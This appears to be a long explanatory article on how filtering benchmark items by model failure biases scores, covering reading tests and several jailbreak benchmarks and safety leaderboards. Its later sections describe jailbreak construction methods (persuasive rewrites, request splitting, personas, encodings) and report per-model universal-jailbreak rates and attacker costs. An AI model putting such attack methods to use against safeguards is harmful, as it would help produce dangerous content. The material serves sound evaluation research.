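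In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the penalty is specific to one trained copy of a model. Workers wrote questions that could be answered with a phrase from a given passage, and kept trying until the model answered one incorrectly. The researchers did this separately against three models, and the three resulting question sets make up the AdversarialQA benchmark. They then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples.

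The BERT copy that the workers had beaten gave no exactly correct answers on the validation questions, while ten retrained copies averaged 19.7%. The averages were 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF, an older and weaker system. An accident of one training run therefore explains part of the original zero, but not most of it, since the BERT model had scored 82.7% on SQuAD, the ordinary reading test whose format the researchers copied.

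Filtered tests can also become outdated quickly. After training on all the available data, RoBERTa gave exactly correct answers to 59.8% of the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human score of 62.6%.

### Eighteen filter models

These projects each used only a few filter models, so it was hard to tell how much the choice of model mattered. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman (2021), tested this with 18 models. It applied AFLite to four existing datasets: the sentence-pair datasets SNLI and MNLI, and the multiple-choice commonsense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

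The researchers changed AFLite so that the simple classifiers learned only from training items, and they applied the removal rule to the test items separately. The models they tested had trained on ordinary, unfiltered data, so any change in a score had to come from the choice of test items. They used each of the 18 models in turn as the filter model, then tested all 18 on each filtered set. The results are averages over several training runs and several runs of AFLite.

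Filtering lowered nearly every model's scores, and its first round usually removed more than half the test items. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The drop was smaller on the two common-sense tests, where models had more room to improve before filtering.

Filtering made the tests harder, but the models' ranking changed depending on which model was used as the filter. On the two sentence-pair tests, the strongest filters distorted the ranking most. On the common-sense tests, the better models still tended to score higher, though not in a consistent order.

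Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. One is that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models. The other is that instability should be expected when every model is close to guessing on most of the test items, because a few lucky answers then decide which model ranks first.

The second reading must be at least partly right. If 1,000 MNLI items survive the filter, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Eighteen models spread evenly from 35% to 45% would be only 0.6 points apart, so a rerun with a fresh sample of items would change the order of many of them. A ranking made of noise is as useless as a biased one for choosing between two models, but a milder filter or a much larger pool could make the ranking more reliable.

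Noise cannot fully explain the results. The researchers also compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the test filtered by that same model. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Noise alone would lower the ranks of strong models, raise those of weak ones, and move models in the middle either way. The consistent fall means that filtering with a model lowers that model's score more than it lowers the others'.

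The weakest models, by contrast, did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the filter model got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, and that a weak filter leaves in the items on which those rules give the wrong answer. A stronger filter model gets many of those items right, so the filter removes them and the weak models' scores rise.

People disagreed more about the items that survived filtering. Each MNLI and SNLI test item has labels from five people, at least three of whom had to agree for it to enter the dataset. Agreement was high among the items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. It was lower among the surviving items, and it fell further as the filter model got stronger. Comparisons between models therefore depended heavily on items whose answers people disputed. Some of these items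 may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, but the researchers could not tell which. The researchers think such items could be valuable if models had to predict the whole spread of human answers, but scoring them against a single correct label is a poor way to use them.

The researchers then tested their models on ANLI and AdversarialQA. Most models scored at chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, and RoBERTa-Large, the opponent in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. This fits the main experiment, but the researchers draw no firm conclusion because only two of the opponents in these datasets were among their 18 models.

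They recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the filter model to show how hard the test is. Using several different filter models might spread the penalty among them but would take more resources. It also wouldn't help with disputed items, because every filter model selected those disproportionately. A one-page version from 2022 adds a third way of making tests harder, which uses a program called TextFooler to alter existing items. All three methods could produce harder tests, but rankings could again depend heavily on the choice of filter model, so they advise researchers to "tread carefully".

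### Does the penalty still exist?

None of the 18 models is a chatbot, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters. The mechanism does not obviously depend on size, since current models also share training data and are built from common predecessors. But these results don't establish how large the penalty would be for a current chatbot.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer Japanese benchmark of unethical medical requests, filters in the opposite direction. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful questions, and a second group of five responded to them. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of the second group refused, reasoning that a refusal showed the question was harmful. Other models then turned these questions into disguised conversations of several messages. If this filter creates a bias, it should favour the five filtering models and related models,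 because the filtering models helped choose questions that they recognise as harmful.

The researchers compared the safety scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, of 15 models from the same families as the filter models and three models from other families. The first group averaged about 7.3 and the second 6.2. The difference was not significant in a rank test (p = 0.30), but the researchers' 95% resampling interval for it, 0.03 to 2.11, just excludes zero. With only three models in the second group, neither result is strong evidence.

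Liu and colleagues point out that the Claude and GPT models account for the whole gap. The other eight insiders averaged 5.96, slightly below the outsiders. They conclude that Claude and GPT are simply safer, which is plausible but hard to check on filtered questions alone. They also note that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that was both a filter and a test subject, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36. That is weak evidence against a bias, because Opus might have led by more without the bias. Any single model also had far less influence on the final items than in the AFLite experiments, because JMedEthicBench required only two refusals out of five and then rewrote every question. A better check would be to run the same 18 models on conversations made from the 1,415 discarded questions and see whether the insiders' lead shrinks.

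### What disappears from the test

Even a filter that treated every model equally could damage a test by narrowing the skills it covers. Bowman and Dahl (Bowman also worked on the 18-model study) argue that if one system clearly beats another on a reading test, that should be strong evidence that it reads better. The test must therefore cover the full range of skills that reading requires, including those that current models already have. A filter that drops the skills one model has mastered breaks this requirement.

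They describe adversarial filtering as "mode-seeking" when it ought to be "mass covering", meaning that it concentrates on the cases where one model fails most, when the test should cover everything the task involves. They also see a bad incentive for developers. A filtered test rewards making different mistakes from the filter model as well as making fewer, so a team could raise its score simply by training on data that the filter model never saw.

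The evidence on coverage is mixed. Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against a model were more varied than ordinary ones, with more paraphrasing and more reasoning across several sentences. Le Bras and colleagues found that the ImageNet photographs AFLite kept, such as one of a monarch butterfly's cocoon, were more varied than those it removed. If the easy part of a pool is repetitive, as AdvBench is, removing it can make the rest look more diverse.

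But Bartolo and colleagues also found fewer questions beginning with "when" and "how", and fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers. They attributed this to the models' skill at matching a question to the right type of answer. The filtered questions are more varied overall, but fewer of them test what the models could already do, which is the loss Bowman and Dahl predict.

In safety testing, the loss would matter most when a new model gets worse at something that older ones did well. Suppose the filter model reliably refused plain requests for help with stalking, so the benchmark contains no such requests. If a later model starts to comply with them, its score will not change.

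Bowman and Dahl would keep an ordinary, unfiltered benchmark and add occasional contests that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. The ANLI project recorded a similar measure. In its first round, the model made confirmed errors on 18% of the statements that workers wrote, and in the second round, a stronger model made them on 8%. The test scores don't show this improvement, because each round's test contains only statements that fooled that round's model.

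### Adding up a score by difficulty

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) shows when the builder of a filtered test can still work out what a model would have scored on the original.

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing item x from the test, and R(x) the tested model's expected result on it. The model's overall score is the average result, weighted by those probabilities:

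score = Σₓ p(x) × R(x)

Now give each item a difficulty level h. The probability of drawing x is the probability of drawing its level, p(h), times the probability of drawing x from among the items at that level, p(x|h). Grouping the items by level gives

score = Σₕ p(h) × [ Σₓ p(x|h) × R(x) ] = Σₕ p(h) × R(h)

where R(h) is the model's average result at level h. The overall score is therefore a sum over difficulty levels, each weighted by its share of the test.

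It follows that if two tests have the same p(x|h), meaning the same mix of items within every level, the model has the same R(h) on both, even if the tests contain different numbers of easy and hard items (Proposition 1 of the paper). Weighting R(h) from the filtered test by each level's share of the original test then recovers the original score. This requires that, within each level, the items in the filtered test are a random draw from the original ones. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call a change to a test "recoverable" if it meets this condition.

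Suppose a pool has 1,000 attacks, which a panel of older safeguards has sorted into 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard ones. A builder wants a harder test and keeps 60 easy attacks, 90 medium ones and all 100 hard ones, choosing at random within each level. A new safeguard gets these results:

| Level | In the pool | In the test | Blocked in the test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
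| Medium | 300 | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Hard | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 169 | 67.6% |

The safeguard blocks 67.6% of the test. Weighting its three rates by the original shares gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, an estimate of the share it would block in the whole pool. Pollsters do the same thing when they interview extra people from a small group and then weight the answers to match each group's share of the population.

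The estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is no worse than for 250 attacks drawn at random from the whole pool. This precision depends on keeping enough easy attacks, because they carry 60% of the weight. With 6 easy attacks instead of 60, the standard error would rise to more than 5 points.

The algebra doesn't require the levels to measure difficulty well. A builder could group attacks by method or type of harm, and the result would still hold if the selection was random within each group.

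### The test on images

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues checked the result on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of many earlier models and divided the scale into five levels.

They made three harder versions of each set. The simple version combined images from an original sample with the hardest images from the rest of the set. The second did the same but took equal numbers of the hardest images from each class, such as shirts or shoes. For the third, they also removed the easiest images. They trained a convolutional network, which is suited to images, and a plainer network on every version, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

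They could then compare two numbers. One was the network's measured accuracy on the original images. The other was the accuracy recovered from the harder test by reweighting. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Images and network | Version | Harder test | Original, measured | Original, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Simple | 69.1 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | Simple | 26.6 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
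| Fashion-MNIST, plain | Simple | 57.3 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| MNIST, plain | Simple | 70.9 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Class-balanced | 70.5 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | Class-balanced | 65.4 | 75.0 | 78.8 |

For the simple version and the one without the easiest images, the figure recovered by reweighting was within 0.8 points of the measured one in all 12 comparisons, even though scores on the harder test and the original differed by as much as 18 points. On CIFAR-10, the network that scored 69.1% is within half a point of the network trained on the original images when both are tested on those images. Comparing the 69.1% directly with the other network's 77.1% on the original images would have made the first network look much worse.

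Balancing the classes caused the largest errors, up to 3.8 points for Fashion-MNIST, where the hardest images come mostly from a few classes. Taking equal numbers from each class changed the mix of classes within the hard levels, which breaks the condition. Builders of safety benchmarks often balance their items by type of harm after filtering, which can cause the same error. They can avoid it by recording each type's share within each difficulty level and weighting by both type and difficulty.

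Removing the easiest images left the lowest difficulty level empty, so the harder test contains no information about how a network does at that level. The recovered scores were still close, but any figure for an empty level has to come from an assumption or from outside the test. The experiments also used small networks and simple images, where an item's difficulty doesn't change. An attack that is hard to block today may be easy to block once developers have trained against it.

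### Dropping everything that one safeguard catches

The usual difficulty filter on a safety benchmark drops every attack that the filter model blocks and keeps the rest, rather than choosing at random within each difficulty level. Suppose the filter model blocks 570 of the 600 easy attacks in the example above. The remaining 30 are easy by the panel's standard but get past this particular model. They are a random sample of the easy attacks only if the model's misses are random, and a model's misses usually have something in common, such as a language or a style of disguise that its training covered poorly.

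The drops in rank that Phang and colleagues measured suggest that a model related to the filter model will often share its weaknesses. Reweighting then makes the estimate worse, because it applies the rate from 30 unusual attacks to all 600.

The builder could instead define the levels by the filter model's own verdicts, so that there are two: attacks it blocked and attacks it missed. The condition now holds for the missed attacks, because the test contains all of them. But the other level is empty. If c is the share of the pool that the filter dropped, s the new safeguard's score on the filtered test and d its score on the dropped attacks, then

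original score = c × d + (1 − c) × s

Suppose the filter dropped 80% of the pool and the new safeguard blocks 70% of what remains. If we don't know d, the safeguard's score on the whole pool could be anything from 14% to 94%, so the filtered score alone barely narrows it down. If the builder doesn't publish c, we can't calculate even these limits.

A record of the discarded attacks would fix this with little work. The builder, or anyone with access to the record, could draw 100 of them at random and run the new safeguard on those. If it blocks 90, the estimate for the whole pool is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The sample would also show whether a new model had lost an ability that the filter model had. Models related to the filter model would still be at a disadvantage on the filtered test, but its results could be reported alongside an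 unfiltered comparison.

Some builders already keep records of discarded items. Sakaguchi and colleagues released the roughly 31,000 questions that AFLite had removed from WinoGrande, mainly as extra training material. Attacks are more sensitive than WinoGrande questions, and publishing them lets developers train on them. But at least one safeguard already blocks each discarded attack, so these are probably less dangerous to share than the attacks that builders normally publish.

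## Jailbreak Distillation: choosing prompts by their success on a few models

Builders of jailbreak benchmarks seldom report how models would have scored without the filter, so controlled comparisons like the ones on reading tests are rare. One exception is *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), in which Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University generated one pool of attack prompts, cut it down by several different rules, and ran each resulting set on the same held-out chatbots.

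Researchers often run a new automated attack on each chatbot they test, so each model is tested on different prompts, and small changes in the set-up can change the result a lot. A fixed set of prompts allows fairer comparisons but soon becomes too easy. Jailbreak Distillation's compromise is to run the attacks once, on a few small models, and keep the most successful prompts as a fixed test. When the test becomes outdated, anyone can rerun the process with newer models and attacks.

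### From 200 requests to 500 prompts

The seeds are HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The researchers applied eight published attack methods to them, targeting four small open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Four of the methods produce a single message, for instance by rewriting the request in persuasive language or revising a prompt until a model complies. The other four produce conversations, for instance by breaking a request into innocent-looking parts.

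The same four models then served as the filter models. Each prompt got a score from 0 to 4, the number of filter models that it broke according to a judge model. The researchers compared four rules for choosing 500 prompts:

- Random selection ignores the scores.
- Ranking by success takes the 500 prompts with the highest scores and breaks ties at random.
- Best-per-goal goes through the seeds in turn. For each seed, it takes the prompt that breaks the most filter models not already broken on that seed, and it keeps going round until it has 500 prompts.
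- Combined selection takes the highest-scoring prompt for each of the 200 seeds, then fills the other 300 places by ranking.

Best-per-goal can pick some prompts arbitrarily. It selects two or three prompts for each seed, and if the first one breaks all four filter models, every later prompt for that seed scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran each set on ten held-out models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and calculated four measures. Effectiveness is the attack success rate averaged over the ten models. Separability is the share of the 45 model pairs in which the two models' 95% confidence intervals for attack success rate, calculated by resampling, don't overlap. This measure is adapted from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which describes a way of building general chatbot tests from users' questions.

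The other two measures concern the seeds. Coverage is the share of the 200 seeds that have at least one prompt in the set. This is narrower than coverage in the general sense because it ignores the kinds of attack. Versatility is the share of seeds for which at least one prompt in the set succeeds against a given model, averaged over the models, so it can't exceed coverage.

These are the results for single-message attacks, in percent:

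| Rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Ranking by success | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Best-per-goal | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100 |
| Combined selection | 80.3 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 100 |

All four sets are the same size and come from one pool, so the differences between them come from the selection rules, apart from some luck in the random draw and the ties. Random selection reaches 53.1%, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench itself, because the attack methods had made the prompts much more effective before selection.

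Ranking by success raised effectiveness by 29 points, which is strong evidence that success on four small models predicts success on other models, including much larger ones. But it also dropped 45 of the 200 seed requests, while random selection dropped 10. Versatility hardly changed, since the average held-out model was jailbroken on about 134 of the 200 requests with either set. Ranking by success therefore produced more working prompts per request, but the average model was no more likely to be jailbroken on a given request.

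The researchers don't list the missing seeds. A seed drops out when none of its prompts jailbreaks enough of the four small filter models, so the missing seeds are presumably the requests those models refuse most reliably. The set can't be used to tell whether a new model has become worse at refusing those requests. All seven of HarmBench's subject categories are still present, so a builder who checked only the categories would not have noticed that seeds were missing.

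Best-per-goal and combined selection avoid this by including every seed. Combined selection covers all 45 seeds and scores only 1.5 points lower on effectiveness than plain ranking, so there seems to be little reason to use plain ranking.

### Why the hardest set separates models less well

Zhang and colleagues say separability fell because most prompts break most models, which leaves the models' scores close together. Their other results support this explanation. On the set ranked by success, at least six of the ten models failed on 90% or more of the prompts. The average failure rate was lower, at 81.8%, largely because one unusual model failed on only 7%. That model is a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, which acts on the model's internal activity. The other nine averaged about 90%.

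Suppose two models fail on 45% and 55% of 500 random prompts. Their 95% intervals run from about 41% to 49% and from 51% to 59%, so the models count as separated. If a harder set multiplies both models' odds of failing by six, they fail on 83% and 88%, with intervals of about 80% to 86% and 85% to 91%. The intervals are narrower, but they now overlap because the gap between the models has halved.

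The same thing happens with easy prompts. HarmBench's plain requests, at 18.4% effectiveness, separated 75.6% of the pairs, the same share as combined selection at 80.3% effectiveness. HarmBench's smaller number of prompts probably explains part of this result, but a test generally separates models best when they fail about half the time, and the random set was already near that rate.

The evidence for this trade-off is thinner than the percentages suggest. Random selection separated 39 of the 45 pairs and ranking by success separated 32, so the whole effect is seven pairs. Best-per-goal separated 38, one fewer than random selection, which is no real difference. The multi-turn results don't show the trade-off at all:

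| Rule, multi-turn attacks | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.0 | 68.9 | 59.5 | 90.5 |
| Ranking by success | 77.5 | 71.1 | 76.1 | 89.5 |
| Best-per-goal | 64.0 | 62.2 | 85.5 | 100 |
| Combined selection | 78.1 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 100 |

Here the most effective prompt set also separates models best, while best-per-goal, the rule that supposedly favours separability, does worst on that measure. Scores must crowd together if they get close enough to 100%, but the level at which this makes models harder to tell apart depends on how the particular models' scores are spread out.

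The measure is also stricter than it needs to be. In the invented example, an ordinary significance test would still find a difference between 83% and 88%, even though their intervals overlap. Because every model answers the same prompts, a builder could also compare the models prompt by prompt, which usually detects smaller differences. The harder sets may therefore lose less separation than they seem to.

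### Average attack success as a measure of quality

Zhang and colleagues treat effectiveness as a quality that every safety benchmark should have. They argue that a benchmark without it reveals few weaknesses and is therefore unreliable. This makes sense if the purpose is to find weaknesses. A developer looking for failures to fix will learn more from 500 prompts if most of them work. It is also useful to know that prompts found on four small open models work on o1 too.

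Average attack success is an odd measure of a test, though, because it depends on the models as much as on the prompts. If every developer fixed its safeguards, the same 500 prompts would become "ineffective", even though their low success rate would be accurate. A builder who then filtered for effectiveness would keep only the prompts that still worked, and the score would again make the models look unsafe.

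Invalid items can also raise effectiveness. One example prompt in the paper asks for a general overview of how people set up an illegal business, so that others can prevent it, and adds that the answer shouldn't encourage anything illegal. Many models would answer this, and whether the answer is harmful depends on how detailed it is. A rule that favours prompts that succeed on many models will select borderline prompts like this one along with real jailbreaks. Best-per-goal and combined selection limit how many places a single doubtful seed can take, but neither can separate valid attacks from invalid items.

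So effectiveness is best read as a measure of how well the attacks transfer between models. Validity, separability and coverage are better indicators of the benchmark's quality, and the random set is competitive on all three.

### What the test for bias could detect

The AFLite experiments found that filtering with a model lowers that model's own rank. A related worry here is that prompts chosen with Llama and Gemma models may be unfairly hard on other Llama and Gemma models. Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing one family at a time from the filter models, rebuilding the benchmark, and testing held-out relatives of the removed family. These are the attack success rates, in percent, and the ranks, with the safest model first:

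| Family removed | Held-out relative | Before | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8 | 93.6 | 6th, then 6th |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1st, then 1st |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2 | 88.6 | 5th, then 4th |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 8th, then 8th |

"Jailbreak Distillation" finds no evidence of significant bias towards the filter models' families. This is a fair summary of the table, where the changes are small, but the test could have detected only one particular kind of bias, and only if it was fairly large.

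All four rates fell. A bias could explain this, but the rates would be expected to fall even without one, because a separate experiment in the paper shows that removing filter models makes the set weaker in general. The paper doesn't compare the fall for Llama's relatives with the fall for unrelated models such as Qwen or Phi, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

Three of the four relatives also fail on more than 90% of the prompts. An unfair disadvantage can add little to a failure rate of 97%, so removing that disadvantage can lower the rate only slightly. The same experiment would have been far more sensitive on the random set, or on any set with failure rates near 50%.

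Removing one family does not remove a bias that all the families share. Without the Llamas, the researchers still select prompts using Gemma and OLMo, which are also small, openly available chatbots with similar kinds of training. If all four models share a weakness that GPT-4o and o1 lack, the selected prompts will exploit it whichever family the researchers remove, and GPT-4o and o1 will look safer than they would on the whole pool. The held-out models included no Claude or Gemini model, so the experiment provides no evidence about those either.

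The researchers also compared whole rankings of the ten models. Dropping the Llama family reversed the order of 3 of the 45 pairs, and dropping Gemma or OLMo reversed 2. Rebuilding the benchmark without any of its original prompts reversed 4. These comparisons are the better evidence against a strong family bias, since removing a family changed the ranking no more than choosing new prompts did. The ranking also looks much steadier than those in the AFLite study, perhaps because a prompt had to work against several models to score well, so prompts were not selected for one model's quirks.

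However, that comparison includes only sets chosen for their success on filter models. Zhang and colleagues ran the random set on the same ten models but report only its averages. We would need each model's score on the random set to tell whether the models rank differently on it than on a selected set.

### Three other ways to aim for difficulty

Jailbreak Distillation selects individual prompts, whereas *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) selects topics. One language model proposes a topic, such as carrying out cryptocurrency scams, and writes a small set of questions on it. A second model answers them. The first model then proposes more topics like those with the lowest scores.

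For tests of knowledge and skill, they search for topics that maximise

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

where the βs are weights. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is high when the models' ranking on the new topic differs from what older tests would predict. The topic must also be important, for instance because many people read about it on Wikipedia. For safety tests, the search maximises the attack success rate alone, subject only to the topic being harmful. Separability and novelty drop out.

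Li and colleagues report a success rate 20% higher than on existing safety sets such as HarmBench. But the safety objective does not reward breadth, so the search can do well by staying with the few topics on which models do badly. Omitting the separability term may have mattered little, since even the knowledge tests, which included it, widened the gaps between models by only 1% on average, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AutoBencher* (2024).

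*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process of building a benchmark. Over about four days, seven AI agents sort, rewrite, translate, deduplicate and filter two million harmful texts. The filter runs every prompt on a random group of models and drops those that get no unsafe response from any of them. The final benchmark has 23,446 prompts.

Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the filter to show that it matters. The unfiltered version had 69,436 prompts and a gap of 12.7 points between the safest and least safe models. With the filter, the gap is more than 30 points, which they describe as stronger discriminative power.

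Most or all of that increase could be an arithmetic effect of the filter, which keeps about a third of the prompts. If no tested model failed on any of the discarded prompts, removing them would multiply every failure rate by about three, and a gap of 12.7 points would become about 38. The models would stay in the same order, and each would have failed on the same prompts as before. The filtered benchmark takes less compute to run, but the wider gap is not evidence that it distinguishes the models any better. Zhu and colleagues also found that cutting the set much further, to only the hardest prompts, widened the gaps again but made the results unstable.

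SSPBench's builders run each prompt on a panel of models and drop it if all of them refuse or all of them comply, according to aiXamine, the evaluation platform that documents the benchmark. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) justifies this with a measure called separability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that handle a prompt safely. Separability is zero when all the models behave alike and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when half of them fail. For SSPBench, a prompt that breaks five models out of ten is therefore better than one that breaks nine, which scores 0.09. Ranking by success would reverse that order.

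The rule suits a test meant only to rank models. Its drawback for safety is that it leaves out prompts that break every model, which are probably the ones developers most need to know about. Without them, a benchmark can't reveal a weakness that the whole industry shares.

Deniz and colleagues also compared selection rules on one pool. When they selected prompts for difficulty alone, 93.2% of model pairs had safety scores that differed by more than one percentage point, compared with 85.2% under random selection. This at first seems to contradict Jailbreak Distillation, where selecting for difficulty made separation worse in the single-message sets.

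The starting points probably explain the difference. On SSPBench's final safety set, the 14 models in the main results behaved safely about 82% of the time on average, so even after selection they failed on fewer than one prompt in five. Harder prompts moved them towards the middle of the scale. In Jailbreak Distillation, random prompts already broke the models about half the time, and harder prompts moved them towards the top. A difficulty filter can therefore improve or damage a comparison depending on how hard the pool was to begin with. (The one-point threshold also flatters harder sets, for the same reason as SafetyFlow's gap.)

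SSPBench separates the roles of its models more carefully than the other projects do. One panel guides the writing of prompts, a second determines which prompts enter the final set, and a third takes the test. When the builders replaced the three small open models in the first panel with small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the final ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.93). This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on which models guide the writing. It is weaker evidence about the second panel, because the experiment didn't change that panel's Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which have the most direct influence on what stays in the test.

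### FAR.AI's leaderboard: a random sample beside an expert one

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four companies' safeguards and reports results for a selected and an unselected set of attacks side by side. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These include 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and additions such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks.

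The researchers drew 1,000 attacks at random from these combinations. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, then put together another 500 by hand, using the additions that tend to work in practice. Both sets are spread about evenly over the 23 strategies, so the expert couldn't rely mostly on a favourite strategy.

The researchers tested whether each attack was "universal", meaning that it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 of the 72 requests. If it worked on at least 4, they tried it on another 24, and if it worked on at least 12 of those, they ran it on all 72.

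The first screen can be lenient because a second test follows. An attack that works on 75% of requests will pass the first screen about 97% of the time, if its successes are independent. An attack that passes by chance on 8 requests must then succeed on 24 different ones and meet a stricter standard. A benchmark that keeps every prompt that worked once has neither the second test nor the stricter standard.

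These are the numbers of universal jailbreaks for the companies' latest models at the time:

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert selection made universal jailbreaks 12 times as common on Grok and 26 times as common on Gemini. A reader would think that nearly any competent attack breaks Grok if they saw only the expert column, but that few do if they saw only the random one. Grok has 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random sample, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert sample. The models rank in the same order in both samples.

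The two samples also show similar patterns of weakness. Across the five areas for Grok and Gemini, the attack success rates in the two samples have a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The correlation is based on only ten points from two models, but nobody could have checked for this similarity without the random sample.

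The random sample was drawn evenly across strategies from the combinations of these 67 blocks, so its percentages can be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. At 6.3%, an attacker who tries combinations at random will need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, and at 1.8% about 56 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of finding a jailbreak at $58 for Grok, under $300 for Gemini, and more than $14,000 for the other two, if one exists. These figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The expert sample's 77% can't be used for such estimates, because it describes one person's choices.

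If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that work is probably below about 0.3%. At that rate, up to 300,000 of 100 million combinations could still work. The judge adds to the uncertainty because it missed 24% of the successful responses in a check against human labels, though it wrongly counted only 2% of the unsuccessful ones as successful.

The expert sample is better for detecting rare failures. Ten of its attacks were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. That improvement would be hard to see in a sample where most attacks do nothing. The expert sample also has no filter model in the usual sense, because the red-teamer chose attacks by experience and didn't tune them to any of the tested models. But that experience came from attacking earlier systems, so the red-teamer could easily have left out a method that has stopped working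 on most models but still works on one of these four. The random sample offers some protection against that.

Even the random sample doesn't represent what real attackers do. The researchers chose building blocks that looked promising and left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which take more resources but can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore tie at zero on both samples. Finding out which of them is harder to break would require a different pool, rather than another selection from this one.

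## The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark: keeping prompts that some models fail and most pass

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces shared tests for AI systems, filters plain requests before turning them into jailbreaks, whereas Jailbreak Distillation filters attack prompts after generating them. MLCommons keeps requests that a few models answer harmfully and most handle safely, then measures how much worse a system behaves when the same requests are disguised as jailbreaks.

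The requests come from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Ghosh, Frase and colleagues describe it in *AILuminate* (2025) as the first comprehensive industry standard for assessing the risks of AI products. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and privacy breaches. Each supported language has more than 24,000 prompts, split between a public practice set and a private official set.

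Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark in *AILuminate Security* and tested 39 text systems. Version 0.7 set out a classification of attacks, but MLCommons (2026) says it is not a benchmark release. Version 1.0, from October 2026, is the first in which Maple and colleagues ran the whole procedure.

### How 12,000 prompts became 264

Like AdvBench's builders, Goel and colleagues wanted requests that models refuse, so they could tell whether a jailbreak had worked. Their 1,200 seeds only partly met this need, since the systems gave unsafe responses about 20% of the time without an attack.

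For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues screened the seeds:

1. They ran about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 systems and had the benchmark's judge mark each response safe or unsafe.
2. Within each hazard, they dropped every prompt with fewer than two unsafe responses.
3. They ranked the rest by how many systems had responded safely and kept the top 75.
4. Two human reviewers chose 24 of the 75.

They did this for 11 hazards, which gave 264 seeds, about 2% of the practice set. They left out the twelfth, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, because the safety standard allows a full answer there if it comes with a disclaimer, and someone using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer.

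The team kept a prompt only if at least two of the 12 systems responded unsafely, which they took as evidence that the prompt can draw out harmful content. One unsafe response might be a quirk of a single model, while a stricter rule would have left fewer candidates. The rule removes prompts that were never hazardous, but it also removes every hazardous prompt that at least 11 systems handled safely. Some of those would make excellent seeds for a jailbreak test because so few systems fail on them without a jailbreak.

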